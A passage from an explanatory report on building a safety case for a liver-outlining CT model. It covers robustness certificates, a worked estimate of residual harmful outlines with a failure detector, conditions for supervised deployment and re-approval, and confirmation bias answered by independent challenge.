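The certificates described earlier could apply to a separate filter that rejects scans of the wrong body part. A certificate for that filter could support one narrow claim under the third claim, that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel gets any of these stored images past the filter. The certificates do not apply to a detector that compares five outlines, because they bound a classifier's confidence.

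Under AMLAS, a team that relies on a proof must also justify that the proved property expresses what the safety requirement is meant to achieve, and that the mathematical model matches the real network and its surroundings. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a network compressed to run on a car's computer. A proof about the original network would not automatically cover the compressed one, so the team must state in the safety case which version the certificate covers.

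They also show how a proof can address something closer to a real hazard. In their road-sign example, they model fog, prove that the checked images keep their correct labels up to a certain fog density, and compare that density with the fog the car will meet. A CT equivalent might model the noise from a lower radiation dose. However, such proofs need a lot of computation and do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

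Removing the certificate from the liver model's safety case would not change the estimate of ordinary risk, because the known failures came from anatomy and disease. The certificate matters mainly for a claim about tampering, where it would be presented alongside the results of attack tests.

### How much risk remains

A case should state how many bad outlines are likely to reach a surgeon. If N is the number of scans, the estimate is

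harmful outputs = N × f × [m × o + (1 − m) × d]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | Share of scans on which the model fails | 3.6% | Measured: 18 of 500 |
| m | Share of failures that the detector misses | 15.3% | Upper 95% limit from the same 18 failures |
| o | Share of unflagged failures that clinicians overlook | 20% | Assumed |
| d | Share of correct flags that staff wrongly dismiss | 0% | Assumed |

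The model fails on 36 of every 1,000 scans. The detector misses up to 5.5 of these failures, and clinicians overlook a fifth of those, which leaves up to about 1.1 harmful outputs, meaning bad outlines that go into use uncorrected. Without a detector, clinicians would overlook a fifth of all 36, or 7.2. If one in 20 harmful outputs changed a patient's treatment for the worse, that would affect up to about 0.06 patients per 1,000 scans with the detector and 0.36 without it.

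The two assumed values deserve the most suspicion. Woodland and colleagues warn that a model that usually performs well can worsen automation bias, and a detector that usually catches the exceptions could add to it.

| Scenario, per 1,000 scans | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the first table | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| Trust in the detector raises the overlooked share to 50% | 7.2 | 2.8 |
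| The same, and staff dismiss 10% of correct flags | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Nobody checks unflagged outlines | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| Outside scans: 5% failures, 45% missed, 50% overlooked | 10.0 | 11.3 |

At a miss rate of 15.3%, complacency alone cannot cancel the detector's benefit, because clinicians who overlooked every unflagged failure would miss 5.5, compared with 7.2 without the detector. But if they overlook half of the unflagged failures, the benefit disappears once staff also dismiss about 15% of the correct flags. At its Houston false alarm rate, the detector would raise about 116 false alarms per 1,000 scans, which gives staff a reason to start dismissing flags.

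The last row uses the five failures on scans from outside hospitals, which are compatible with a miss rate of 45%. With so little evidence, a new hospital cannot rule out that the detector makes matters worse. The true miss rate is probably much lower, but the hospital should measure it in a silent trial.

The calculation also assumes that the detector's misses and the clinicians' oversights are independent, which they may not be. A wrong outline that five networks agree on may also look plausible to a surgeon, so clinicians could overlook far more than 20% of the failures the detector misses. In the mammogram study described earlier, second readers overlooked most of the cancers that the first reader had missed. An outline that leaves out part of a liver is probably easier to spot than a small cancer, but nobody has measured by how much.

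7.2 may not be the right comparison either. If staff at this hospital now draw outlines by hand and two in 1,000 contain a serious error, a system that lets 2.8 through would be less safe, however much time it saved. The hospital should measure the errors in its present practice and set the acceptable number before it sees the results.

The safety case should give a predicted number of harmful outputs rather than a percentage of confidence in the whole case, because the hospital can later compare that number with what happened. NASA (2016) examined proposals for calculating such a percentage and found little evidence that the results are trustworthy.

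### Conditions for the first patients

The case should name the conditions under which supervised use, with its independent check of every outline, may begin and continue.

#### Authority to stop

A named person must be able to switch the system off at once, without asking the manufacturer or the project's sponsor, and someone must hold that authority at night and at weekends. In England the hospital's clinical safety officer is an obvious choice.

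A numerical rule for pausing the system makes poor results harder to explain away. Suppose the hospital pauses the system if the independent checks find three missed failures in the first 500 scans. At a failure rate of 3.6%, this would happen about 6% of the time with a detector that misses 5% of failures, about half the time with one that misses 15.3%, and about 90% of the time with one that misses 30%. The rule reliably catches only a very poor detector, so the hospital should also pause the system after any missed failure that harms a patient.

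#### A fallback

The hospital must keep enough staff who can outline livers by hand, both for when the system stops and for flagged scans, which made up about 15% of the internal scans in Houston. The software also has to handle its own faults safely. If the detector crashes, staff could mistake the absence of a flag for approval, so the system should withhold every outline until the detector is working again.

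#### Limits on scope

The hospital could begin with adults, one purpose and the scanner models used in the silent trial. It should then widen the scope one step at a time. If it adds a scanner and a new patient group in the same week and failures rise, nobody will know which change caused the rise.

#### Re-approval after changes

AMLAS requires the deployment stage to be repeated for every update. NHS Digital also requires the manufacturer and the hospital to agree in advance on who manages each change. How much work an update needs depends on which claims in the safety case it affects.

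| Change | Claims it reopens | Before clinicians see outlines again |
|---|---|---|
| New detector threshold | Detector, staff | Measure misses and false alarms on labelled local scans that played no part in choosing it |
| New scanner or scan settings | Dangerous inputs, detector | Check the model's accuracy, then recalibrate the detector |
| Retrained outlining model | Dangerous inputs, detector, monitoring | Search for failures again in silent mode |
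| New purpose | All five | Write a new case |

Retraining the model requires more work than any other technical change. The hospital may not be able to reuse its stored failures from the old model, because the new one may outline those scans well and fail on others. Approval should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, because patients and working habits change even if the software stays the same.

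### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, that was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the official review, in which Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and found that it had missed the key dangers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

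The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that the safety case format invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that has to show a system is safe will look for evidence of safety. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

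Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, replied to the critics in 2020. They reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that teams always write the case at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but add that one could ask the same questions of any safety activity. Their reply is fair, but it does not show that safety cases work. The best argument for safety cases is that they make claims and assumptions open to challenge, which is useful only if someone challenges them.

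The liver case shows how bias could enter without any dishonesty. Its author could count failures by majority vote, which gives 3.6%, although the most experienced reader would have counted about 10%. The author could also quote the published confidence interval for the detector's sensitivity, which runs from 100% to 100%, and assume that clinicians overlook only 20% of failures. Each choice is defensible, but all of them lower the estimate. If the failure rate were 10%, the detector missed 24% of failures (a rough guess from its results when one radiologist labelled the scans) and clinicians overlooked half of those, the system would let through 12 bad outlines per 1,000 instead of 1.1. The same model without a detector would let through 20 or more, so the system would still be an improvement, but a surgeon might not accept it.

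The usual remedy is an outside reviewer. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) considers competent external reviewers a good defence but notes that they are typically involved only occasionally, and mostly late, when changes are expensive. It recommends that the team search for defeaters at every step and record the search. It also describes the countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false.

For the liver model, a challenger from outside the project would write the case that the system is not acceptably safe at this hospital. The challenger needs the scans and the readers' individual labels, not just the summary, and should report directly to whoever has the authority to stop the system. The manufacturer should not choose the challenger or be able to end the challenger's contract. The hospital could also test the review by planting a few errors in a draft, such as a miscounted failure or a study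 from the wrong scanner. If the challenger finds only one of five planted errors, the lack of other objections is weak evidence that the rest of the draft is sound.

A challenger who earns credit only for finding faults can also do damage. *Assurance 2.0* warns that excessive caution fills cases with unnecessary evidence and can cause good systems to be rejected. Each objection should therefore come with an estimate of its effect on the number of harmful outputs. For the liver model, that number could more than double depending on how many failures clinicians overlook, so the hospital should study this before paying for a tighter certificate.
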